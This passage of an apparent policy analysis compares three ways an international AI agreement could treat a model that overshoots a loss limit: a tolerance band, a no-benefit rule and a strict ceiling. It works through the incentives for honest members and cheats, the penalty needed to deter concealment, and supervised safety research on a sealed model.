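### Tolerance, no benefit or a strict ceiling

The agreement could treat this case in at least three ways. A *tolerance band* would excuse small overshoots, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for nuclear tests. A *no-benefit rule* would not penalize an honest overshoot but would use the sealing and the ban described above to stop the member from profiting from it. A *strict ceiling* would treat any crossing as a breach, whatever the cause, and require the member to delete the model and pay a penalty.

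| Rule | Honest members | Cheats | Safety research on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance band of 0.01 | Keep the model and lose nothing | Can aim for 0.690 and gain about three weeks of progress | Unrestricted |
| No benefit | Lose the use of the model, but can continue from an earlier copy | Gain only know-how, as long as inspectors can detect secret use | Allowed under supervision |
| Strict ceiling | Must stop well short of the limit, and have a reason to hide accidents | Lose heavily if caught, and have no reason to confess | Ends when the member deletes the model |

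The tolerance band is easiest on honest members, but over time it would move the limit. Once everyone knew that the judges excused a loss of 0.690, companies under commercial pressure would plan for 0.690. Some of their runs would then end at 0.685 by accident, and the members would have the same argument about a lower figure.

A strict ceiling leaves no such room, but an honest member can protect itself by stopping early. With a standard error of 0.003, it would have to aim for 0.707 to keep the risk of an accidental breach to 1%, and would lose a little over two weeks of progress. If it could rely only on a forecast with a standard error of 0.01, it would have to aim for about 0.723 for the same risk, and would lose almost eight weeks. Members with the best measurements would therefore lose the least progress, which is a useful incentive to measure well. But after an accidental breach,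 a member that expects the same penalty as a cheat may decide not to report it.

Under the no-benefit rule, a member loses much less by reporting an overshoot. The rule also reduces the advantage of a breach, which in the repeated prisoner's dilemma lets players safely forgive more mistakes. But it works only if the member stops using the model. Suppose secret use would be worth $500 million and inspectors have a 60% chance of detecting it in time to prevent any gain. The expected gain from secret use is then $200 million (0.4 × 500), so a penalty imposed 60% of the time would have to exceed about $333 million to outweigh it. The rule therefore needs a heavy penalty for concealment, even though it imposes none for the overshoot itself.

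Safety research is the hardest part to get right. The sealed model may be the only one in existence just past the limit, and studying it could help members reach the milestone for lifting that limit. But research into what a model can do also teaches the company how to get more out of it. Dean and Larsen count work that advances both safety and capabilities as capabilities work, and the same rule would suit a sealed model. Inspectors could approve experiments on monitoring it or detecting deception, run them on isolated computers, and share the results with all members so that the company responsible for the overshoot gained no private advantage.

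The best choice for a limit on loss is probably the no-benefit rule with a very narrow tolerance for errors in the official test. A tolerance of 0.003 would give someone who cheats only about a week of progress. Members need much less forgiveness under a compute cap, and a strict ceiling would rarely punish anyone who had been careful.
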